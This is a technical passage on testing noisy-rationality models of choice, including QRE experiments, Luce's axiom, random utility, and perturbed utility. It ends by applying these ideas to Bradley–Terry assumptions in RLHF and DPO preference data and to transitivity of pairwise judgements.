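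Their main example is a matching pennies game with two adjustable prizes, m₁ and m₂. Each cell gives Player 1's payoff and then Player 2's:

| | Player 2: action 0 | Player 2: action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: action 0** | m₁, 8 | 8, 16 |
| **Player 1: action 1** | 8, m₂ | 16, 8 |

Let q be the probability that Player 2 chooses action 0. If we keep m₁ fixed and change m₂, q changes but Player 1's payoffs stay the same. The difference in expected utility between Player 1's two actions is then linear in q, because expected utility is a probability-weighted average. If we plot how often Player 1 chooses action 0 against q, the curve shows the shape of the noise distribution.

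We can then repeat this with another value of m₁. The straight line has a different slope, but the noise distribution must come out the same, which makes the model testable. Econometricians call the noise distribution over-identified, meaning that the data determine it in more than one way.

For example, suppose that Player 1 chooses action 0 as often when m₁ is 16 and q is 75% as when m₁ is 40 and q is 30%. The difference in expected utility must be the same in both cases, so going from 8 to 40 is worth four times as much to Player 1 as going from 8 to 16. Player 1 must then also choose action 0 equally often when m₁ is 16 and q is 62.5% and when m₁ is 40 and q is 25%. If the frequencies differ, QRE with fixed noise is false for this player, whatever the shape of the noise and the player's attitude to risk.

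The method can also detect a non-payoff preference for one action. When m₁ is 16 and q is 50%, Player 1's two actions are equally good. If Player 1 chooses one of them more often, the noise is biased towards that action.

### How often the test makes mistakes

Hoelzemann and colleagues approximated the utility function with a polynomial and the noise with a mixture of two bell curves. To test QRE, they let behaviour depart from the model over a central range of prizes, which covered about half the observations, and checked whether the fit improved by more than would be expected by chance.

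They first tried the method on simulated players who really did follow QRE. These players were averse to risk, and their noise was a mixture of two logistic distributions. A test at the 5% level should reject such players about 5% of the time. Each figure comes from 1,000 simulated experiments:

| What the researcher assumes | 200 rounds, symmetric noise | 200 rounds, asymmetric noise | 2,000 rounds, symmetric noise | 2,000 rounds, asymmetric noise |
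|---|---|---|---|---|
| True utility and true noise | 6.4% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Nothing about the shape of either | 8.7% | 16.1% | 6.7% | 7.7% |
| Linear utility, true noise | 35.7% | 17.9% | 100% | 94.4% |
| True utility, logit noise | 7.5% | 52.4% | 33.2% | 100% |

When the test relied on a false assumption about utility or noise, it often rejected QRE for players who followed it, and more data usually made these false rejections more common. A researcher who rejects logit QRE may therefore have found only that the noise doesn't follow a Gumbel distribution.

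A flexible test could have the opposite weakness and accept almost anything. To check this, Hoelzemann and colleagues simulated players with wrong beliefs. A "level-1" player expects the opponent to choose at random, while "level-2" and "level-3" players expect an opponent one level below their own. All three respond noisily to their beliefs. With 2,000 rounds, the flexible test rejected QRE at least 98% of the time when both players had the same level. With 200 rounds, it rejected QRE almost every time for level-3 players, but only 26% to 70% of the time for level-1 and level-2 players.

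### The experiment in Vienna

In December 2022, Hoelzemann and colleagues ran the matching pennies game with 100 students at the University of Vienna. Each student stayed in one role and played 200 games against changing opponents. The two prizes each varied from 10 to 48 in steps of 2, which gives 400 combinations. Each student received their earnings from one randomly selected game, so they had no reason to spread risk across games.

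Hoelzemann and colleagues first treated everyone in the same role as a single player. As with Golman's mixtures, a flexible noise distribution can represent people whose noise differs, as long as they share a utility function. The test rejected QRE under all four sets of assumptions:

| Utility of money | Noise | Test statistic (above 12.6 rejects at the 5% level) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Logit | 245.7 |
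| Flexible | Logit | 181.5 |
| Linear | Flexible | 94.7 |
| Flexible | Flexible | 93.8 |

With 10,000 decisions per role, even small departures from a model lead to rejection. The models with flexible noise still achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over random guessing, and more than the models with logit noise did.

The estimated noise clearly differed in shape from logit noise. People made more small errors and more very large ones than logit noise of the same variance would produce, and fewer moderate ones. Utility was close to linear except for prizes above about €40, where people were somewhat risk-averse. When the model allowed flexible noise, a flexible utility function improved the fit only slightly.

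The noise also had a nonzero mean. Hoelzemann and colleagues report that participants overvalued the action at the top of the screen by about €3, roughly 6% of the largest prize. Most applications of QRE assume there is no such bias, and logit QRE with a single β cannot represent it.

They then tested whether each student responded noisily to the opponents' actual behaviour, with a separate utility function and noise distribution for each student. With linear utility and logit noise, they rejected this for 70% of students at the 5% level. The rejection rate fell to about 50% when they relaxed one of these assumptions and to 30% when they relaxed both.

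Some of this decline is expected, since more flexible models fit better. But in the simulations, the flexible test of a single player kept most of its power even with 200 rounds. It rejected at least 93% of the players who responded to wrong beliefs, and only 8% to 13% of those who responded correctly. This suggests that many of the rejections under the usual assumptions came from the assumptions, but also that the remaining 30% isn't just chance and a minority of the students did violate the model. Their noise may have changed, or they may have had wrong beliefs about their opponents or cared about what their opponents earned. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

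*Quantal response equilibrium with a continuum of types* (Friedman and Gonçalves, 2025) extends tests of this kind beyond games with a finite number of possible situations. Its tests apply to games with two actions in which each player has private information that can vary continuously, such as their own strength in a conflict.

### Does noise depend on the stakes?

Both experiments tested invariance together with the rest of the model, so it matters how plausible invariance is. It is open to doubt when the stakes change a lot. In the lottery-ticket example, a β of 0.85 per dollar means the person takes the worse ticket 30% of the time when it costs them $1. If we multiply all the prizes by ten, the same β implies they take it only 0.02% of the time. But someone who misjudges a $5 ticket by a dollar may well misjudge a $50 ticket by ten dollars, and would then still choose the worse ticket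 30% of the time.

Haile and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious whether noise should stay fixed or grow with the stakes. One attraction of QRE is that it explains why people make fewer mistakes when mistakes would reduce their payoffs more. If noise grew in proportion to the stakes, QRE would no longer explain this.

Logit QRE with a fixed β implies that behaviour changes systematically with the size of the payoffs, even if the Nash equilibrium stays the same. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber tested this directly in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000). They found little support for it, and the model fit significantly better when they allowed players to differ.

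Haile and colleagues collect further evidence from studies of other games, and most of it goes against a fixed β:

- Capra and colleagues (1999) explained how behaviour changed across versions of the "traveller's dilemma" with a single noise distribution.
- Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) formally tested a fixed distribution and rejected it.
- Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) found that a fixed distribution predicted behaviour poorly across different games. Like Cason and Reynolds (2005), they suggested that the noise varies with the scale of the payoffs.

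These findings don't necessarily mean that any one person's noise changed. In the example group with two values of β, the fitted β fell from 1.10 to 0.28 as the payoff gap grew, although each person's β stayed the same. Golman reports that Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer improved the fit to data pooled across games by letting β differ between people. The estimation method can also affect the results, as it did in the last periods of Ochs's game. Bland and Turocy (2024) compare the two standard methods in detail.

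### Does noise shrink with experience?

Noise may also change while the payoffs in the table stay the same. McKelvey and Palfrey, and later Fey and colleagues, found that the best-fitting noise distribution changed as players gained experience, as Haile and colleagues note.

Data from Ochs's game suggest the same. In the first 16 periods, Row's first action was worth 0.23 cents more than the second, and Row chose it 52.7% of the time. By periods 33–48, Column's behaviour had changed and the advantage was only 0.14 cents, yet Row chose the first action 61.0% of the time. If this difference isn't due to chance, no single noise distribution can account for both sets of periods. With logit noise, Row's β would have to rise from about 0.47 to about 3.2, as if Row had learned to judge the payoffs more accurately.

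This is a practical problem for experiments in which payoffs change over time. If participants play the low-stakes games first and the high-stakes games later, practice could hide an increase in noise caused by the higher stakes. Varying the order of the games lets researchers separate the two effects. In Vienna, the order of the prizes was random.

### What happens if β can change

Many researchers deal with unstable noise by estimating a separate β for each treatment (each version of the game in an experiment), but this removes the test. We saw that no fixed noise distribution could explain someone who takes A 80% of the time when it is worth $1 more than B and 70% of the time when it is worth $2 more. With a separate β for each decision, the Boltzmann model fits both perfectly, using β = 1.39 for the first and β = 0.42 for the second. In a choice between two options, the only remaining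 restriction is that people choose the better option at least half the time.

With three or more options, the Boltzmann formula still restricts the frequencies within each treatment. But the model no longer predicts how behaviour changes between treatments, so a good fit in every treatment does not test whether people respond to payoffs as the model describes.

A compromise is to let the noise change according to a rule. For example, β could be proportional to some power of the size of the payoffs, which adds one unknown, the exponent. For a choice between two options, two levels of stakes are enough to estimate β and the exponent, and a third level tests the rule.

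Another compromise is to assume invariance when only the other players' payoffs change. Haile and colleagues consider this more plausible, because a player's own stakes stay the same across the games. Hoelzemann and colleagues also extend their method to noise that depends on a player's own payoffs but not on the opponent's. In Melo and colleagues' card games, Column's payoffs never changed, so Column's choices tested only this weaker assumption. Those choices satisfied all 20 inequalities in the pooled data.

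## Changing the menu

Tests of invariance require known payoffs because we have to know how much each option improved. But we can test the noisy-rational model without knowing what any option is worth if we change only which options are available and their values stay the same.

Suppose a commuter can travel by train, car or bike, but on some days one of these isn't available. The invented table gives the share of days on which the commuter takes each:

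| Menu | Train | Car | Bike |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Train and car | 55% | 45% | – |
| Train and bike | 60% | – | 40% |
| Car and bike | – | 65% | 35% |

We can check such a table against Luce's axiom (the strictest condition), the Block–Marschak inequalities, or regularity (the loosest).

### Luce's axiom

Luce's axiom, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the odds between two options to be the same on every menu. If P(x|M) is the probability of choosing x from menu M, then

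P(x|M) / P(y|M) = P(x|N) / P(y|N)

for all menus M and N that contain both x and y.

The Boltzmann model with fixed values implies this, because its odds of x over y are exp(β·(v(x) − v(y))), which doesn't depend on the menu. The converse also holds. Let γ(x) be the share of x when everything is available. On any smaller menu the odds must stay the same and the shares must add up to 1, so P(x|M) is γ(x) divided by the sum of γ over the options on the menu. Setting v(x) to log(γ(x))/β gives the Boltzmann formula.

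With free rewards, the Boltzmann model can fit any choice frequencies on a single menu. The commuter's four menus give five independent frequencies, but the model has only two reward gaps to fit them with, so the frequencies must satisfy three restrictions. With five options and all 26 menus of two or more, there are 49 independent frequencies and only four reward gaps.

The commuter violates Luce's axiom. When all three options are available, the odds of choosing the car over the bike are 35 to 25, so under the axiom the commuter should choose the car 58% of the time when the train is cancelled, but actually chooses it 65% of the time.

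### Random utility and rankings

In a random utility model, the noise can have any distribution, even one correlated across options, as long as that distribution doesn't change with the menu. Each day the commuter draws a utility for every option and takes the available option with the highest utility. Only the order of the utilities affects the choice, so the model amounts to a fixed probability for each ranking of the options.

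In 1960 H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak derived inequalities that all such models satisfy. Let A be the full menu, j an option and B a set of other options. The Block–Marschak polynomial is

K(j, B) = Σ (−1)^(|B| − |C|) · P(j | A without C)

where the sum runs over all subsets C of B, including the empty set and B itself. Under random utility, K(j, B) is the probability that every option in B beats j while j beats everything else. It therefore can't be negative.

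For example, the commuter takes the train on 40% of days when all three options are available and on 60% when there is no car. On the extra 20% of days, the car must be the favourite and the train second. With three options, we can work out the probability of every ranking in this way:

| Ranking | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Train, car, bike | 65% − 35% | 30% |
| Train, bike, car | 35% − 25% | 10% |
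| Car, train, bike | 60% − 40% | 20% |
| Car, bike, train | 40% − 25% | 15% |
| Bike, train, car | 55% − 40% | 15% |
| Bike, car, train | 45% − 35% | 10% |

None of the probabilities is negative, they add up to 100%, and they reproduce the original table. For example, the car ranks above the bike in three of the rankings, whose probabilities add up to the observed 65%. A random utility model therefore fits the commuter's choices perfectly, although no Boltzmann model with fixed values does.

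Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that, for any number of options, some random utility model produces the observed frequencies if all the polynomials are nonnegative. Random utility therefore places no restrictions on choices from menus beyond these inequalities.

Neither Luce's axiom nor the Block–Marschak inequalities refer to payoffs. Someone who usually picks the worst option can satisfy both, so these tests can't show that people tend to choose what is better for them.

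### Red buses and blue buses

A well-known example shows why Luce's axiom may be too strict. Suppose a commuter takes the car on half of all days and a red bus on the other half. The bus company then paints half its buses blue, and the commuter doesn't care about colour. Given only two of the three options, the commuter would choose each half the time, so Luce's axiom implies that each is chosen a third of the time when all three are available. Painting the buses would therefore reduce car trips from half of all days to a third.

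More plausibly, the car keeps its 50% and each bus gets 25%. The odds of the car against the red bus then rise from 1 to 2, which violates Luce's axiom. But random utility can explain these choices with four equally likely rankings. The car comes first in two of them and last in the other two, with the buses in either order. The car never ranks between the buses, because whatever makes one bus attractive that morning does the same for the other. Independent Gumbel noise can't represent this correlation.

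*Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) traces objections to the axiom back at least to Gerard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book. A violation may mean only that some options are similar, so it is much stronger evidence against the Boltzmann formula than against noisy rationality.

### Regularity and the attraction effect

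Regularity requires only that adding options to a menu never raises the share of an option already there:

P(x|M) ≥ P(x|N) whenever N contains everything in M

Every random utility model satisfies regularity, because on any day when x beats everything on the larger menu, it also beats everything on the smaller one. With three options, any choice probabilities that satisfy regularity also fit a random utility model. Each ranking probability in the commuter's table is an option's share on a two-option menu minus its share on the full menu, so if regularity holds, none of them is negative. With four or more options, choice probabilities can satisfy regularity and still not fit any random utility model.

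The best-known violation of regularity is the attraction effect, which Joel Huber and colleagues described in 1982. Suppose the researcher adds a decoy that pays $3 for certain to the lottery-ticket example. The decoy is clearly worse than B, the certain $4, but not clearly worse than A, the gamble. If the decoy makes B look better and B's share rises from 30% to 35%, the ranking of decoy first, B second and A third would need a probability of −5%. No random utility model with a fixed distribution can explain this, whatever the tickets are worth to the person.

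*Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly* (McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2006 survey in which Rieskamp and colleagues called the effect "highly robust". The effect was the only evidence against regularity that the survey documented.

Choice overload can also violate regularity. If adding products makes shoppers more likely to leave without buying, then the share choosing "buy nothing", an option they already had, has gone up. Evidence on how common this is has been mixed. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022) argue in *A Better Test of Choice Overload* that the usual tests are too weak to detect it reliably. They built more powerful tests from the mathematical conditions for random utility and found strong evidence of overload in a new experiment.

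These violations refute the assumption that neither the values nor the noise distribution depends on the menu, but not the general idea that people choose better options more often. If the shares after adding the decoy are 64% for A, 35% for B and 1% for the decoy, they still follow the order of the expected payoffs.

Noise that grows with the size of the menu can have the same effect. Suppose a person follows the Boltzmann formula with a β of 3 when choosing between options worth 1 and 0, so the worse option gets 5% of the choices. If adding another option worth 0 makes the decision confusing enough to lower β to 1, the first 0-value option's share rises to 21%.

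### Removing actions in games

In a game, removing one of a player's actions can change how the other players behave, which changes the expected payoffs of that player's remaining actions. Haile and colleagues identify two kinds of game in which this doesn't happen.

In the first kind of game, only one player has a strategic decision, because the other players' payoffs don't depend on what anyone else does. Those players behave the same way when the strategic player loses an action. The second kind is a leader–follower game, in which one player moves first and the other sees the move before responding. If the leader loses an action, the follower has no reason to respond differently to the remaining ones. In both kinds, each remaining action keeps the same expected payoff for the player whose menu changes, so the Block–Marschak inequalities apply to that player's choices. Haile and colleagues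 prove that behaviour is consistent with QRE exactly when these inequalities hold.

With three actions, four versions of a game give nine inequalities. One version has all three actions, and the others have one pair each. Three of the inequalities are redundant because they follow from the other six, which express regularity.

This approach assumes that the random terms of the remaining actions keep the same joint distribution when other actions are removed, which Haile and colleagues call a fixed stochastic structure. Invariance implies this assumption, because removing an action is equivalent to lowering its payoff to minus infinity. The assumption can also hold when invariance fails, for example when someone's errors about an action grow with its payoff, because removing other actions doesn't change the payoffs of those that remain.

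### Perturbed utility

A random utility maximiser always takes the option that seems best at the moment. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study people who instead choose the probabilities themselves. Such a person maximises

Σ [u(x)·p(x) − c(p(x))]

where u(x) is the utility of option x, p(x) is the probability of choosing it and c is a convex cost function. The cost may represent the effort of avoiding mistakes. It may also represent a wish to hedge when people are unsure what they want. Fudenberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva in which most participants gave different answers to the same question several times in a row, even though they knew that it would be repeated.

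If c(p) is p·log(p)/β, the choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann formula. With other cost functions, the odds between two options can depend on what else is on the menu. Suppose one option is worth 1, the others are worth 0, and c(p) is −log(p). The better option is 1.62 times as likely to be chosen as the other when there is one other option, and 1.10 times as likely as each of the others when there are ten.

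The model is testable even when both u and c are unknown. At the maximum, the probabilities satisfy

c′(P(x|M)) = u(x) + λ(M)

where c′ is the slope of the cost function and λ(M) is a single number for each menu, which is higher when the competition is weaker. Because c′ is an increasing function, this has two consequences that we can check directly:

- Options have the same order of popularity on every menu.
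- If one option has a larger share on menu M than on menu N, so does every other option that is on both.

The second consequence implies regularity, which means that removing an option never lowers the share of a remaining option. If it lowered one remaining share, it would lower all of them, and the shares would then sum to less than one.

The full condition, which Fudenberg and colleagues call Ordinal IIA, is a looser version of Luce's axiom. It requires that, for some increasing function f, the ratio f(P(x|M)) / f(P(y|M)) is the same on every menu. Luce's axiom is the case where f leaves the probabilities unchanged. Fudenberg and colleagues also give an equivalent condition that researchers can check in a finite number of steps without knowing f.

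Perturbed utility is neither stricter nor looser than random utility. The train commuter's choices satisfy random utility but not perturbed utility. The commuter chooses the train more often than the car, so under perturbed utility the train should also do better against the bike. But the commuter chooses the train over the bike 60% of the time and the car over the bike 65% of the time.

Fudenberg and colleagues give an example of the opposite kind with four options. The utilities are −1 for w, 3 for x and 0 for both y and z, and the cost function is again −log(p). The share of w depends on the menu as follows:

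| Menu | Share of w |
|---|---|
| w, x | 19.1% |
| w, x, y | 17.7% |
| w, x, z | 17.7% |
| w, x, y, z | 16.1% |

The share falls whenever we add an option, as regularity requires. But under random utility, the probability that w beats x but loses to both y and z would be 19.1 − 17.7 − 17.7 + 16.1, or about −0.2%.

Perturbed utility doesn't solve the problem of the red and blue buses, because it doesn't allow the car and the red bus to be equally popular as a pair but not when the blue bus is added. It can't explain the attraction effect either, since it implies regularity. Fudenberg and colleagues note that more general versions, in which the cost depends on the option or the menu, can violate regularity, but these are also harder to refute.

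### Experiments with every menu

A full test of random utility needs data on choices from every menu of two or more options, because each option's probability of being chosen from each menu appears in at least one of the inequalities to be tested. McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues collected such data from 141 people, who chose among five lotteries. Each person saw all 26 menus six times, mixed with 40 choices among other lotteries to make the repetition less obvious. At the end, each person played one of their chosen lotteries for real money.

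The researchers measured the evidence for each person with a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two models. Here the models were random utility and an alternative that allows any choice probabilities:

| Bayes factor | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Favours random utility by 2.7 to 3.5 | 22 |
| Favours random utility by less than 2.7 | 93 |
| Favours the alternative by less than 2.7 | 17 |
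| Favours the alternative by 2.7 to 20 | 5 |
| Favours the alternative by more than 50 | 4 |

For any one person, even perfect data could favour random utility by a factor of only about 17, because the alternative model includes all random utility models and gives them a prior probability of about 6%. Evidence against random utility has no such limit. Taken together, the data suggest that between 80% and 96% of people satisfy random utility.

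This result doesn't conflict with the attraction effect. The lotteries came from an experiment by Amos Tversky designed to produce inconsistent choices between pairs. Lotteries with larger prizes had lower chances of winning, so none was clearly worse than another and none could serve as a decoy. The data also hardly distinguished random utility from regularity.

McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober (2024), in *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice*, then tested choice at the population level. They asked 1,042 Canadians about 32 topics, including pizzas, paintings and flights. Each topic had five options, and about 40 people saw each of its 26 menus. Nobody saw more than one menu per topic, so earlier answers about the same options couldn't influence later ones.

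If every member of a population satisfies random utility, the population as a whole does too. For most subjects, the data either slightly favoured random utility and regularity or were inconclusive. The combined evidence favoured them much more strongly, even though the researchers had designed some of the menus to produce the attraction effect and similar anomalies. With 40 people per menu, however, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so small violations would be easy to miss.

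The experiment also tested whether an option's share on a menu of three is at least the product of its shares against each of the other two, as independent noise requires. The data strongly rejected this condition for three subjects. That doesn't show that any individual's noise is correlated, because a mixture of different people can violate the condition even if each person satisfies it.

Random assignment of menus matters in such experiments because different kinds of people may otherwise face different menus. Seshadri and Ugander show that mixtures of choice patterns that each satisfy Luce's axiom can then come arbitrarily close to any pattern. If cyclists mostly live where there are no trains, for example, comparing areas with and without trains would mix differences between people with the effect of the menu.

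### How much data Luce's axiom needs

Luce calculated that an accurate comparison of the odds on a two-option and a three-option menu could take thousands of choices. For the train commuter, even if we knew the predicted 58% for the car exactly, we would need about 400 choices between car and bike to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from the actual 65%.

Economists later developed formal tests, starting with McFadden, Tye and Train in 1977. Most of these tests fit a Boltzmann model with and without one of the options and check whether the estimates agree. Seshadri and Ugander report that, in simulations, these tests often reject data that satisfy Luce's axiom, even in extremely large samples, and often fail to reject data that violate it.

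Seshadri and Ugander derived a minimum number of choices that any test needs to reliably detect violations of at least a given size, including the hardest to detect. If violations can occur on any menu, this minimum grows exponentially with the number of options, because there are so many menus on which the odds might change. Going from 20 options to 40 multiplies it by more than 800. If the researcher considers only menus of two, the same increase doubles it.

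These are worst-case results for tests that must catch every kind of violation. A researcher who suspects a particular violation, such as one caused by two nearly identical options, can test for it with far less data. But a general test that finds no violation among dozens of options only weakly supports the Boltzmann formula, unless the sample is very large.

### Menus that nobody observes

In these experiments, the researcher decides what is on the menu. In reward learning, the researcher often has to guess. Jeon and colleagues list the menus that different kinds of feedback imply:

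| What the person does | Menu |
|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | The two trajectories shown |
| Demonstrates a task | Every trajectory the person could have produced |
| Pushes a robot's arm | Every push the person could have given |
| Switches a robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction the person could have given |

The researcher shows people the menu only in the first row. In the other rows, the researcher assumes a menu, and Jeon and colleagues point out that it may be wrong.

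The red-bus problem is especially serious for demonstrations, because a robot can usually reach its goal by many nearly identical paths. Suppose one path goes left around an obstacle and three similar paths go right, and people go each way half the time because they have no preference. Each path on the right gets about 17% of the choices. A robot that treats the four paths as separate options in the Boltzmann formula will infer that going left is worth 1.1/β more than each path on the right.

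If we can choose the menu freely, we can also make the model fit almost anything. When every option has the same reward and the menu contains seven copies of A and three of B, the model predicts that people choose A 70% of the time. We can match any other frequency as closely as we like by changing the number of copies of each option.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose a correction for similar trajectories. They divide the usual Boltzmann weight of each trajectory by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

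P(ξ) is proportional to exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

Here R(ξ) is the reward of trajectory ξ, and s(ξ, ξ′) is its similarity to trajectory ξ′, which falls as their features become more different. The sum runs over all trajectories on the menu, including ξ itself. Three identical paths on the right each get a third of the usual weight, so together they count as one. The model has an extra parameter for how quickly similarity falls, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it from the trajectories alone, so it can't be adjusted to fit people's choices.

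They tested the idea by asking people to choose a path across a grid. In a control group, with one good path on each side of an obstacle, 47.5% went left. Another group had two additional good paths on the right:

| | Share going left |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann prediction | 23% |
| Prediction with the similarity correction | 47.5% |
| Observed | 41% |

The observed share differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the corrected one. However, this group had only 37 people, and the test treated the control group's 47.5% as exact, although it came from 40 people. If we allow for the uncertainty in both groups, the result is about 1.8 standard errors from the Boltzmann prediction, just short of significance at the usual 5% level.

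Bobu and colleagues also report that reward inference was more accurate in simulations where they knew the true reward, and more robust when a robot arm learned from people's demonstrations.

The correction can violate regularity, though. Suppose there are two equally good paths, and we add a terrible path that is 80% similar to the one on the right. Hardly anyone takes it, but it makes the right side more crowded, so the predicted share going left rises from 50% to 64%. In the attraction effect, by contrast, a bad option makes people more likely to choose the good option that resembles it. An experiment with decoy paths could therefore test the correction.

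The robot's assumed menu can cause trouble by containing similar trajectories, by including options that the person couldn't have chosen, or by leaving out some that they could. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies mistakes of the last two kinds and finds that their effects on the inferred reward differ considerably, with some neither helping nor harming on average.

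## Testing pairwise preference data

Most reward models for language models learn from pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. We can use this data to test whether choices from different pairs are consistent with each other. We can't use it to test regularity, because annotators never see a menu with a third option, or monotonicity, because we don't know the true rewards.

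The Bradley–Terry model makes a precise prediction about pairwise preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains that this model underlies the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to pairwise comparisons and then train the language model to earn a high reward. It also underlies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. DPO measures a response's reward by how much more likely the language model is to produce it than before DPO training, and puts that reward into the Bradley–Terry formula.

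### Log-odds that add up

Let L(A, B) be the log-odds of choosing A over B, which is log(P(A over B)/P(B over A)). Under the Bradley–Terry model it equals β·(v(A) − v(B)). If we add L(A, B) and L(B, C), the value of B cancels, which leaves

L(A, C) = L(A, B) + L(B, C)

In the earlier example of three prizes, a 70% share corresponds to log-odds of 0.85. Two of these add up to 1.69, so the third share had to be about 84%. Luce's axiom has the same consequence for pairs.

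The rule can fail when two options are nearly the same, as with the red and blue buses. Suppose response A is identical to response B except that it corrects a typo, and response C is quite different but about as good. Annotators choose A over B 95% of the time, because the typo is the only difference, and they choose B over C half the time. The Bradley–Terry model then implies that they choose A over C 95% of the time, but fixing one typo might raise the share who choose the response over C only from 50% to 52%.

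### One restriction for each cycle

To count the restrictions in a dataset, we can draw a graph with a point for each response and a line between any two responses that annotators compared. Each line supplies one choice frequency. A connected piece of the graph with n points has n − 1 free reward gaps, so the number of restrictions is

lines − points + separate pieces

This is also the number of independent cycles in the graph. If a line connects every pair of the graph's N points, the number is (N − 1)(N − 2)/2 (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026, *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*).

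| Comparisons | Lines | Points | Pieces | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B, B with C, C with D | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Three responses, all pairs | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Four responses, all pairs | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Ten responses, all pairs | 45 | 10 | 1 | 36 |
| 100,000 prompts with one pair of responses each | 100,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

Four responses form four triangles, but if the log-odds add up in three of them, they also add up in the fourth.

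The last row describes a common way to collect preference data, in which each prompt has its own two responses. The graph therefore has no cycles. If the reward can take any value for each response, the Bradley–Terry model is saturated, so it fits every frequency exactly, however many prompts there are.

A real reward model can't set each response's reward independently, because one neural network scores them all. If the network could use only a response's length and politeness, its two weights would have to fit 100,000 frequencies and could easily fail to. But that failure might mean only that annotators care about something else. For a large network, the practical test is whether it predicts comparisons outside its training data. Success would still be weak evidence for the Bradley–Terry formula, because any other increasing function from reward gaps to probabilities would predict the same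 winners from the same rewards.

Some datasets contain many cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) describes a collection of 4,030 jokes in which each joke appears in 14 pairs and five annotators rate each pair. That makes 28,210 pairs and 24,181 restrictions. But with five ratings per pair, each frequency is very imprecise, so a test has to combine evidence from many cycles.

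We can learn a little even from one judgement per pair. If three judgements are independent, the probability that they form a cycle is

P(A over B)·P(B over C)·P(C over A) + P(B over A)·P(C over B)·P(A over C)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds around a cycle of three options add up to zero, so the product of the three choice probabilities is the same in both directions. Multiplying the two products together gives three factors of the form p(1 − p), each at most 1/4, so the result is at most 1/64. Since the two products are equal, each is at most 1/8. Cycles can therefore make up at most a quarter of all triples on average, the rate coin tosses would produce.

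This limit is loose. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which introduces a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 when these models act as judges. A Bradley–Terry judge with enough noise could produce any of these rates, so the rates alone don't refute the model.

### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Researchers often test looser conditions that don't depend on the logistic formula. Suppose that people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Okahara and colleagues define three conditions on how often they choose A over C:

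- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** at least half the time.
- **Moderate stochastic transitivity:** at least as often as in the less decisive of the other two pairs.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** at least as often as in the more decisive of the other two pairs.

Here is what each condition requires if people choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time:

| Assumption | Share choosing A over C |
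|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77.8% |
| Strong transitivity | at least 70% |
| Moderate transitivity | at least 60% |
| Weak transitivity | at least 50% |
| Random utility | at least 30% |

The last row follows from counting the rankings that a random utility model draws. At most 30% of the draws put B above A, and at most 40% put C above B. Every draw that puts C above A must do at least one of these, so C can beat A at most 70% of the time. In general,

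P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, note that with up to five options, pairwise choices fit a random utility model exactly when they satisfy all the triangle inequalities. With more options, the choices must also meet further conditions.

How much transitivity we can expect depends on the noise. If the noise is i.i.d., the difference between two random terms has the same symmetric distribution for every pair, so the choice probability is the same increasing function of the value gap for every pair. Suppose A is worth at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C. The gap between A and C is then at least as large as either of the other two gaps, so people choose A over C with at least the probability that they choose A over B or B over C. Strong transitivity therefore holds for any i.i.d. noise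 distribution.

Normally distributed noise that is correlated or unequal across options guarantees only moderate transitivity. The probability of choosing A over B then depends on the value gap divided by the standard deviation of the difference between their noise terms. These standard deviations behave like distances, so the one for A and C can't exceed the sum of those for A and B and for B and C, while the value gap for A and C equals the sum of the other two gaps. The ratio for A and C is therefore at least as large as the smaller of the other two ratios. The typo example fits this pattern. A and B share most of their errors, so the standard deviation for that pair is tiny and a small improvement wins 95% of the time.

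If we assume only that the noise in each pair is symmetric, people choose the better option in every pair at least half the time. This guarantees weak transitivity, because the true values can't form a cycle.

### A majority cycle from consistent annotators

Random utility in general doesn't guarantee even weak transitivity. Suppose annotators belong to three groups of equal size, and every annotator follows a perfectly consistent ranking:

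| Group | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | | A, by two-thirds | B, by two-thirds | C, by two-thirds |

Suppose three annotators rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, from best to worst. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. If we pick an annotator at random for each comparison, the choices fit a random utility model, because each follows a ranking drawn from a fixed distribution. Random utility models can therefore violate weak transitivity. None can produce a cycle with three equal majorities larger than these, because the triangle inequality limits the sum of the three winning probabilities to 2, and here each is 2/3.

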